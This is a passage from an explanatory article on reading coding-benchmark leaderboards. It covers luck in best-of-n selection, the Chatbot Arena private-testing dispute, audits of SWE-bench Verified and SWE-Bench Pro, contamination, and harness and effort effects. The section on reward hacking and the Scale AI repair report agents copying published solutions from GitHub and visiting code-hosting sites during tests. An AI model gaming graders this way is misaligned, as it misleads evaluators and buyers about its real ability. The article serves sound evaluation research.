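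| Number of attempts | e_n | Gain with independent errors | Gain from repeated runs on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |

The gain grows slowly with more attempts, and going from ten to 50 adds only 0.7 points in the last column. But in many launch tables the top models are no more than 0.7 points apart, so even a few extra attempts could change their order.

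Averaging runs removes most of the problem. If the lab reported the mean of its ten runs, its expected gain would be zero. FrontierCode's makers average five runs, which in the example would cut the spread in the reported score from 1.0 point to about 0.45. If four effort settings were equally good, reporting the highest of their four averages would then add only about half a point.

Real candidates are rarely equally good, so the highest score tends to belong to a version that really is better. Let τ be the standard deviation of the versions' true quality, and σ the standard deviation of the part of the error that differs between versions. On average, the winner's score will exceed the typical version's by e_n × √(τ² + σ²). A share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that excess is real, and the rest is luck. If τ and σ are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage should disappear in a new test. The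 distinction between real advantage and luck is central to the best-known dispute about private testing.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests. The main leaderboard covers all kinds of conversations, not just coding, so the dispute over it is another analogy for coding benchmarks.

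*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish the score of only one. The researchers collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta and ten to Google. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. The three months also included the run-up to Meta's release of Llama 4, so other companies may have tested more at other times.

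The researchers could not see the private scores, so they ran their own test to find out what a company might gain. They submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

They then simulated testing more versions. According to the main text, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, which the text does not support.

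The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. They also argued that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. In their own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrank towards zero as new votes came in. They added that any company could test privately and that they had published the policy in March 2024.

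Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so noise could explain the 17-point gap between them. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from such a gap, which here made a difference of four places in the ranking.

Singh and colleagues and the operators disagree less about how much luck can raise a score than their language suggests. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the appendix by Singh and colleagues gives a gain of 17.7 points. Their approximation overestimates the gain, and using the e_n value in the table above gives about 14 points, not far from the operators' 11.

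Most of the disagreement is about versions that really differ. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes real differences with lucky scores, and says that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". An example in the researchers' appendix supports this objection. Its 50 versions have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured score has an error of about 6.3 points. By the formula above, the winner should score about 47 points more than the typical version, of which about 43 would come from a real difference and four from luck.

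But "real" here means only that Arena's visitors prefer the model's answers. After Meta launched Llama 4, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Until they added the downloadable version as a separate entry, someone who chose Llama 4 Maverick for its Arena score would have downloaded a different model from the one that earned it.

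Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The calculation for identical versions is the strongest evidence because both sides arrived at similar figures.

Arena's operators have changed some of their rules. They first promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. Under the broader policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model that was tested anonymously before release as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive, but the policy doesn't give a number. Companies that give the public early access to a model on Arena must also confirm in writing that they will release the same model,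 and Arena removes the score if they don't.

Arena's 2026 policy still lets companies test several versions and withdraw the ones they dislike. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every tested version's score and to set a limit, such as three versions at a time. The policy does neither. It deals fairly well with lucky scores, but a company with many versions can still pick the one voters like most.

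Coding benchmarks don't receive a steady supply of new votes as Arena does. A lab that picks the best of ten versions on SWE-Bench Pro can run the winner again, which will correct for a lucky run. But if the winning version happens to suit those tasks, it will do well on them again, and only new tasks can show whether it also does better elsewhere.

### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

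Readers of a launch table do not know how many versions a company tested, so they cannot subtract the gain expected from luck. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden versions a company could have tested before a published lead stopped being convincing.

A test of whether one model is better than another can start with the lead divided by its standard error. If the two models are equally good and neither company picked the best-scoring of several versions, a lead of more than 1.64 standard errors in favour of a given model should occur only 5% of the time. A company that tested 27 versions had 27 chances to get a high score by luck. The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by 27, which raises the required lead to 2.90 standard errors.

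That is too strict when the versions resemble one another, for the same reason that shared tasks reduce the gain from picking the best of ten. In the researchers' main scenarios, 27 related versions required the same margin as between five and 19 independent ones. Their method therefore gives a range of answers, because the more alike the hidden versions were, the more of them there can be before a lead falls short of the required margin.

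Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open-weight models on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. On the first edition, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors. With the Bonferroni correction, that lead remains convincing for up to 11 hidden versions. The limit rises to 13 if every pair of versions has a correlation of at least 0.42, and to 17 if the correlation is at least 0.56. A limit of 27 would require a correlation of at least 0.69, or higher after allowing for errors in the other estimates. The third-placed model's lead of 1.81 standard errors is no longer convincing at three versions. On the second edition, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors remained convincing under every correction for 27 versions.

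Most leads on the board were too small to distinguish from chance, even before correcting for selection. Of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different organisations, only three exceeded the uncorrected threshold of 1.64 standard errors. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours on a list of nearly 400 models are bound to be close, so these results are little guide to models far apart. A reader should first check whether a lead could be ordinary chance, and consider hidden versions only if chance is an unlikely explanation.

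The correlation between versions is hard to estimate, even with access to all of them. In one family of five related models, it was 0.90 across all questions pooled but only 0.46 for the kind of average the leaderboard uses, which gave equal weight to a large knowledge test and a small mathematics test. The mathematics test had 8.6% of the questions but produced about 91% of the random variation in the average. Treating whole subjects in the knowledge test as the random unit raised the correlation to 0.92.

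The expected gain in the best-of-ten calculation depends heavily on the correlation. It is 1.13 standard errors at a correlation of 0.46 and 0.44 standard errors at 0.92. In an equal-weight average of coding benchmarks, a small benchmark could also contribute most of the chance variation.

The method also assumes that the company chose all its candidates before it saw any scores. The calculation doesn't cover a company that looks at its benchmark results, adjusts the model and tests again, and that company's advantage could be larger.

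Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask companies how many candidates they tested and for a record of when they finalized the list. Alternatively, a company could choose its best version on one set of tasks and report that version's score on a separate set. The number of rejected versions would then not matter, because the company would not have used the second set to choose.

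## Checking that the benchmark itself is sound

A model's lead on a benchmark can mean little if the tasks are faulty, even when the lead is too large for luck or hidden versions to explain. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the most widely used coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew its support for both within five months. The best-known figures from those audits are easy to misread.

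### Which way each fault moves a score

| Fault | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are too strict | Correct patches fail because they differ from the original programmer's code | Too low |
| The prompt omits requirements | Tests check behaviour that the task description never mentions | Too low |
| Tests check too little | Wrong or incomplete patches pass | Too high |
| Contamination | The model met the task or its solution in training | Too high |

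OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of each fault that lowers scores. One task concerns Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but the task description doesn't mention that name. An agent that solves the problem without using that name will fail, because the test file crashes before it checks anything.

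Another task comes from SymPy, the algebra library. The original repair fixed three reported bugs in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

Weak tests can let incorrect solutions pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that involves adding a cache, which stores results so that a program need not fetch them again. The tests check only how the code handles errors, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

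Faults that lower benchmark scores and faults that raise them don't simply cancel out. Suppose that 80 of a benchmark's 500 tasks have hidden requirements, and that two models each solve 90% of the other 420 but none of the faulty ones. Both would score 75.6%. If one of them has memorized the published solutions to 20 of the faulty tasks, its score rises to 79.6%, giving it a four-point lead even though it is no better at programming.

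### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to remove unfair ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks.

OpenAI selected 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49 tasks and checked behaviour that the description left out in 26, and seven tasks had other problems. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers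 to do the same.

The 59.4% (82 tasks) is a share of only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tasks are bound to be more common in that group. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. o3 reliably solved the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit, so their tests are unlikely to be too strict, although they could be too weak. The audit's figures are therefore of little help in judging how many wrong patches pass.

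A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached. But in April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which means the model failed only about 30 tasks per run and passed at least 51 of the 82. OpenAI had called these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" even for the most capable model or human. Either many of them were easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought, or the model guessed or remembered what the tests required.

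### Evidence that models had seen the answers

SWE-bench tasks come from popular public projects, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible. The tests for one task require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a recollection that the setting was added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework used in the task.

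This shows how knowledge of what happened after a repair can help a model pass an unfair test. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 had memorised the benchmark, because a programmer who had read Django's release notes could know the same thing.

OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and human solution for each task, and told it to spend up to 15 turns trying to draw remembered details out of three other models:

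- Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID number and reproduced the exact code change, including the line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a one-line description and produced the exact condition that the human programmer had added.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in another task and quoted a comment there word for word.

The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt revealed so little. The Opus example is weaker because the human solution had deleted that comment, so the model could have learned it from an older copy of the project. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples show that all three companies' models had seen some of the material. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

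Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorization for Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared every patch with the human solution and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. It looked for signs such as identical code where a programmer had several options, and ignored similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models had produced a suspicious patch and scored the models again.

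At its main setting, the filter removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, from original leads of 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 9.5 on a multilingual version and 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Memorisation that the filter can detect therefore explains only a small part of these leads.

The filter would miss a model that remembers the idea behind a fix but writes the code in its own way. When Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back, Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same while the older models' scores fell. Anthropic acknowledged that this would be consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones. Because Anthropic rescored only its own models, the results can't decide a close comparison with another company's model.

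### SWE-Bench Pro lasts five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The company's tests had found some contamination there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. However, leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, a period that began before the recommendation. OpenAI carried out another audit and published the results on 8 July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

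An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests several times, and a researcher then made the final decision. This gave a total of 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task, which gave a total of 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

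Unlike the 59.4%, these are shares of the whole benchmark. They may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Engineers and agents disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

The audit also gives reason to question the top score. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes were on tasks whose main fault should normally have made them harder. With the agents' lower counts, there were at least 26 such passes. Some of these could be good guesses, such as picking the function name that the project's conventions suggest. Others probably came from memory or from looking up the solution.

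### What happened when the makers repaired it

Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, the company that created SWE-Bench Pro, reviewed all 731 of the benchmark's tasks and repaired it. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking problems reported by automated audits. They could correct unclear instructions, but they did not change tests to match wrong instructions, and they discarded tasks with faulty tests. They accepted a correction only if another engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, wrote a patch from the new text alone that passed the tests.

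The new version has 642 tasks. The team discarded 89 of the original tasks and repaired 391, so it removed or changed 480, or 66% of the original benchmark. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the main fault was in the grading software or the test environment. Often the team only stopped the grader from running a project's entire test suite, which could crash or run out of time. The 66% figure therefore doesn't measure how many of the old grades were wrong.

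Some repairs clearly did change grades. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample" without the ".app" at the end, but the instructions didn't include this detail. No agent had solved the task before the detail was added, and all five systems that the researchers checked solved it afterward. In other tasks, the old grader failed correct patches when the agent had sensibly updated a file that the tests also needed to change. Anthropic's Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way.

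The grader fault could have changed the ranking, since it penalised only agents that updated those files. Whether it did is unknown, because Dan and colleagues rank the models only on the new version. They do give scores for both the full set and a "Hard" split of 51 tasks, and the order differs between the two:

| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
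| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Sonnet 5 by 1.7 points on the full set but trails it by 29.4 points on the Hard split. That reversal is much too large to be chance, but the way the team chose the hard tasks may exaggerate it. A task qualified only if at least two of five model families had failed it, so each family's own failures helped determine which tasks it faced. At the top of the Hard split, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 are only five tasks apart, and Dan and colleagues warn that the split does not separate the top four models.

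The full repaired benchmark is almost saturated for the best models, as Opus 5 failed just four of 642 tasks. It is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for checking that an agent product still works after an update. The repair also did not address memorisation, which is possible because the public solutions are older than the models.

### Passing without doing the work

Reward hacking means passing the grader without doing the work the task is meant to test. An agent might download the published solution or interfere with the grading. Unlike contamination, reward hacking happens during the test, so testers can often catch it by reading a record of the agent's actions, or prevent it by cutting off access.

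Early in the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of them. That difference of 114 tasks is almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, far more than the usual gap between leading models. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

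The rate depends on the model and the setup. When the researchers gave Opus 5 internet access on the new version, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Some of those visits may have been harmless. The researchers now block internet access while the agent works and apply its patch to a fresh copy of the project before grading.

Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro. Its version history records that in June 2026 it removed its own hard version of the benchmark from the Coding Agent Index and added DeepSWE, but doesn't give a reason. OpenAI's audit can't have prompted the change, because the audit came later, in July. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports that Artificial Analysis made the same swap in its general Intelligence Index, and describes DeepSWE as less likely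 to end up in training data. That is a plausible but unconfirmed motive. Artificial Analysis now has rules for scoring reward-hacked attempts as zero.

### Auditing the passes as well as the failures

Most audits start from tasks that models fail, so they find unfair tests more readily than weak ones. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead started from 4,487 passing attempts from five benchmarks and used AI agents to search for errors in each patch.

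TestJack's agent breaks the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes new tests for them. A new test counts against a patch only if it checks something the description requires, the human solution passes it, and the patch fails it. A second agent rejects tests that require more than the description does. If most of the models overlook a requirement that is only implied, TestJack treats this as a flaw in the description and does not count it against the patch.

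| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share rejected | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

Overall, TestJack rejected 34.4% of the passing attempts. That figure includes honest attempts that missed an unusual input, so it isn't the rate at which agents cheated. It also mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounted for 80% of the rejections.

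The DeepSWE figure is surprising because DeepSWE's makers wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks. Longer tasks have more requirements to miss, which may partly explain the figure. Still, an index that replaced SWE-Bench Pro with the original DeepSWE reduced the risk of contamination but still had weak tests.

The lower scores in the last column are only partly corrected, because TestJack can turn a pass into a failure but never rescues a correct patch that an unfair test rejected. On SWE-Bench Pro, where weak and unfair tests are both common, the true figure could be higher than 36.4%. The decisions also depend on the judgment of a single model, GPT-5.5. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version that reuses each new test on other attempts at the same task, but the full audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. On the two SWE-bench benchmarks they tested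 only GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, so those rows cannot show whether weak tests favour one company's models over another's.

Automated audits are attractive because human review is expensive. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) estimates that reviewing a task takes just over an hour and costs about $100, or roughly $73,000 for a benchmark the size of SWE-Bench Pro. The paper presents ExLabel, a tool that learns from earlier human decisions to identify unclear descriptions and inadequate tests. ExLabel wrongly flagged 3.3% of the clear descriptions and 15.1% of the adequate tests. The researchers kept only tasks on which all reviewers had agreed, so the tool would probably make more mistakes on disputed cases.

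### Auditors who also compete

OpenAI has an interest in the benchmarks it audits. In April 2026 its GPT-5.5 was 5.7 points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, and in July OpenAI declared the benchmark unreliable. In its earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose tasks that its own model had failed, so every fault it found helped excuse that model's failures. It might have produced a different list of faulty tasks if it had chosen ones that a rival's model failed.

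The main findings still hold up. Scale AI had reason to defend SWE-Bench Pro, but its researchers repaired or removed more tasks than OpenAI had called broken. Anthropic, which led OpenAI on the benchmark in April, found signs of memorisation in its own models' answers. Ganhotra asked for the verdicts on individual tasks, but these remain unpublished, so outsiders can't check them.

Both companies have also continued to use scores they have reason to doubt. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score despite its own note about memorisation. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 announcement that its screens had flagged some tasks in three SWE-bench benchmarks. It said that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" without those tasks but gave no scores for the remaining ones, so readers cannot check the claim.

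A company can also leave a contaminated benchmark out of its report. Anthropic omitted MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, from its Mythos Preview report because many of the images were in the training data and it could not work out how much this had helped the model. Disclosing contamination in a footnote is better than not mentioning it, but a buyer comparing two models also needs to know how many points are in doubt.

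### Four checks for a reader

The first thing to check is when the tasks' solutions became public, which can be years before the benchmark's latest release. SWE-Bench Pro V2, for example, is a new release with older solutions. If the solutions were online before the model's training cutoff, the model may have seen some of them.

The next check is whether the tasks are public. Private tasks are harder to memorise or look up, but outsiders can't inspect them for unfair or weak tests. Newly written tasks with no published solution are a reasonable compromise for a while. If the tasks are public and agents had internet access, the published results should state that someone checked for copied solutions.

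The next step is to search for the benchmark's name together with "audit". If an audit reports a percentage, it matters what it is a percentage of, since the same 82 faulty tasks can be 59.4% of a sample or 16.4% of a benchmark. It also matters whether the auditors examined passes, failures or a random selection. The lack of a published audit is not evidence of quality, since it may only mean that nobody has examined the benchmark.

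Finally, readers can check the models' scores on a cleaned subset, which leaves out the suspicious tasks. A lead that stays about the same on the subset is more trustworthy, especially if the company has also rescored its rivals. If the lead disappears, it's reasonable to conclude that the benchmark hasn't separated the models. A subset has fewer tasks and therefore a larger standard error, so a change of a point or two in either direction may be noise.

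## Checking that scores were produced under the same conditions

A benchmark with sound tasks can still rank two models unfairly if the testers ran them differently. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran SWE-Bench Pro on several models in the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives a model a command line and no other tools. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the companies' own figures and, for OpenAI's models, with a second run in OpenAI's Codex harness.

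| Model | Terminus-2, run by CAIS | Codex, run by CAIS | Company's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Going by the companies' figures, GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points. In the shared harness, GPT-5.4 trails by 6.2 points.

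The harness explains much of the reversal. Every GPT model that CAIS tried scored between 4 and 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, with the largest gap for the older GPT-5. But CAIS's Codex scores were still 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's. CAIS had hidden each project's later history and blocked GitHub so that agents could not copy the published fix. If OpenAI did not do the same, that could account for part of the shortfall. Different machines or chance could account for the rest.

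### What can change while the model stays the same

| Condition | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Harness | It determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it still sees and when it stops |
| Reasoning effort | More computation can solve harder tasks, but it can also lead to edits that nobody asked for |
| Token and time budget | An agent that reaches a limit before it finishes usually fails |
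| Machine resources | A program that needs more memory than the tester allows will crash |
| Internet access | The agent may find the published solution |
| Number of attempts | A score rises if one success in several attempts is enough |
| Benchmark revision | Repairing or removing tasks makes the test easier or harder |

These conditions also affect one another. For instance, a harness that wastes tokens lowers scores more when the token budget is small, and internet access helps most when an agent has the time and persistence to search.

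### Why studies of harnesses disagree

Several other teams have swapped harnesses and found much smaller gaps than CAIS did. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's solve rate differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and all but the largest gap could easily have been chance. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the Belgian research centre imec tested two models in Codex, Claude Code and a harness called Pi. Every combination solved between 28 and 33 of 64 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, or 44% to 52%.

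Both studies found larger differences in cost or token use. With GLM-5.3-Flash, imec's full set of tasks cost about $23 in computer time with Codex and $45 with either of the other harnesses. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task as Goose. That ratio is probably too high, because Goose's count for one of the models works out to only about 750 tokens a turn, even though an agent normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far on every turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses may count tokens differently.

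The agents also failed in different ways. Goose mostly gave up when stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. OpenCode's timeouts are partly due to the setup, because it was the only one of the three without a turn limit.

A small score gap between harnesses means little unless we know how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that single runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore used repeat runs as a baseline. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and counted how many tasks changed between pass and fail. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the result on 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping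 the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

No harness led consistently across the seven models. On a larger set of 447 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. But Liu and Han found two large exceptions, both involving OpenCode. It trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks.

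These results look so different from CAIS's partly because CAIS compared a bare command line with a finished product, while imec compared three popular products. Scores also depend on how well a tester connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A wide spread between harnesses can therefore reflect careless setup.

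The models also differ. Most of Liu and Han's models come from companies other than the makers of the three harnesses, whereas CAIS moved GPT models out of OpenAI's own harness. A model trained with one set of tools may handle others badly, and Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost as much as 29 points in another. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks and found almost no difference between Codex (55.6%) and the independent harness deepagents (54.4%).

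Averages can also hide opposite effects. Arjmandi found that Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. On the 61 tasks from real projects, Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind, but on the 19 contest puzzles it was 23.7 points ahead. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, also found that switching between Claude Code and Codex helped some models and hurt others.

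The smaller studies could miss a real effect. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. The results from imec and from Vats and Golev are therefore consistent with either no harness effect or one large enough to change the rankings in a launch table.

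This evidence suggests that switching between well-made harnesses usually changes a score by less than 5 points, but that some pairings of model and harness produce much larger gaps. A correction measured on one model can't be applied to another.

### Reasoning effort

Running a model at a higher effort level usually raises its score. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article by Jain from Cursor, gives results for Opus 4.8 at five effort levels on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The score rose with each increase in effort, from 79.5% at low to 91.2% at max.

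Those agents had internet access and could read each project's history. When Jain removed the history and blocked most of the internet, the scores ranged from 74.4% to 82.0%. The gain from raising effort from low to max fell from 11.7 points to 7.7, so about a third of it depended on that access, probably because a model at higher effort also searches harder for the published fix.

FrontierCode is an exception to the rule that more effort helps. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, a copy of Cognition's October 2026 data, lists each model at its highest-scoring effort level. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 appear at medium, while GPT-6 Astra appears at max. This supports the report that Opus 5 scores lower on FrontierCode above medium effort. The list leaves out the other levels, so it doesn't show how large the drop is or whether it could be due to chance.

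There is a good explanation for such a drop. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*, FrontierCode developer Cheng-Yuan Lee described a bug that Opus 5 fixed at low effort by changing one character. At the second-highest level, xhigh, it made the same fix and also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code. Lu and colleagues describe how FrontierCode can limit which files a patch touches and how many lines it changes. If the project's maintainer has made that limit essential, a patch that exceeds it gets zero even if the code works. A benchmark that only runs tests would give both of Opus 5's patches full marks.

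The Decoder also notes that Opus 5 did slightly worse at max effort than at xhigh on Frontier-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Lee's explanation may not cover this result.

Anthropic recommends starting with xhigh effort for coding, but the top entry on the FrontierCode list used medium effort, so a customer who follows that advice is using a different agent variant. Each company also defines its own effort labels, so two models at "high" may do very different amounts of work. The CursorBench leaderboard handles this better because, according to Epoch AI, it lists most models separately at each effort level with the cost per task, which lets a buyer compare models at the same price.

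Sometimes one model beats another regardless of the effort setting chosen for the other. On FrontierCode's hardest tasks, for example, Fable 5 at medium effort beat Opus 4.8 at every effort level, according to the newsletter Critical Insights.

### Limits on tokens and time

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long coding sessions fill that space with old test results and file listings. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, set a limit of 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of a harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One version kept the whole conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, a difference of 17 percentage points. Few customers would choose such a tight limit, so the result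 shows how much a harness can matter when space is short rather than in normal use.

There is usually also a limit on the length of a single response. This limit probably caused some of OpenCode's losses with Qwen3.8-27B in Liu and Han's tests. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, although that gain could be due to chance.

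The same limit can restrict some models more than others. The strongest models rarely reach the eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its response limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The Terminal-Bench team had not turned on a setting that allows longer responses, and says that doing so might have helped.

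Testers must also decide how to grade an agent that runs out of time. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code the agent had written. Of the 81 runs that hit the limit, 22 had already produced a working patch. The original plan was to count every timeout as a failure, which would have failed all 22.

### The machine

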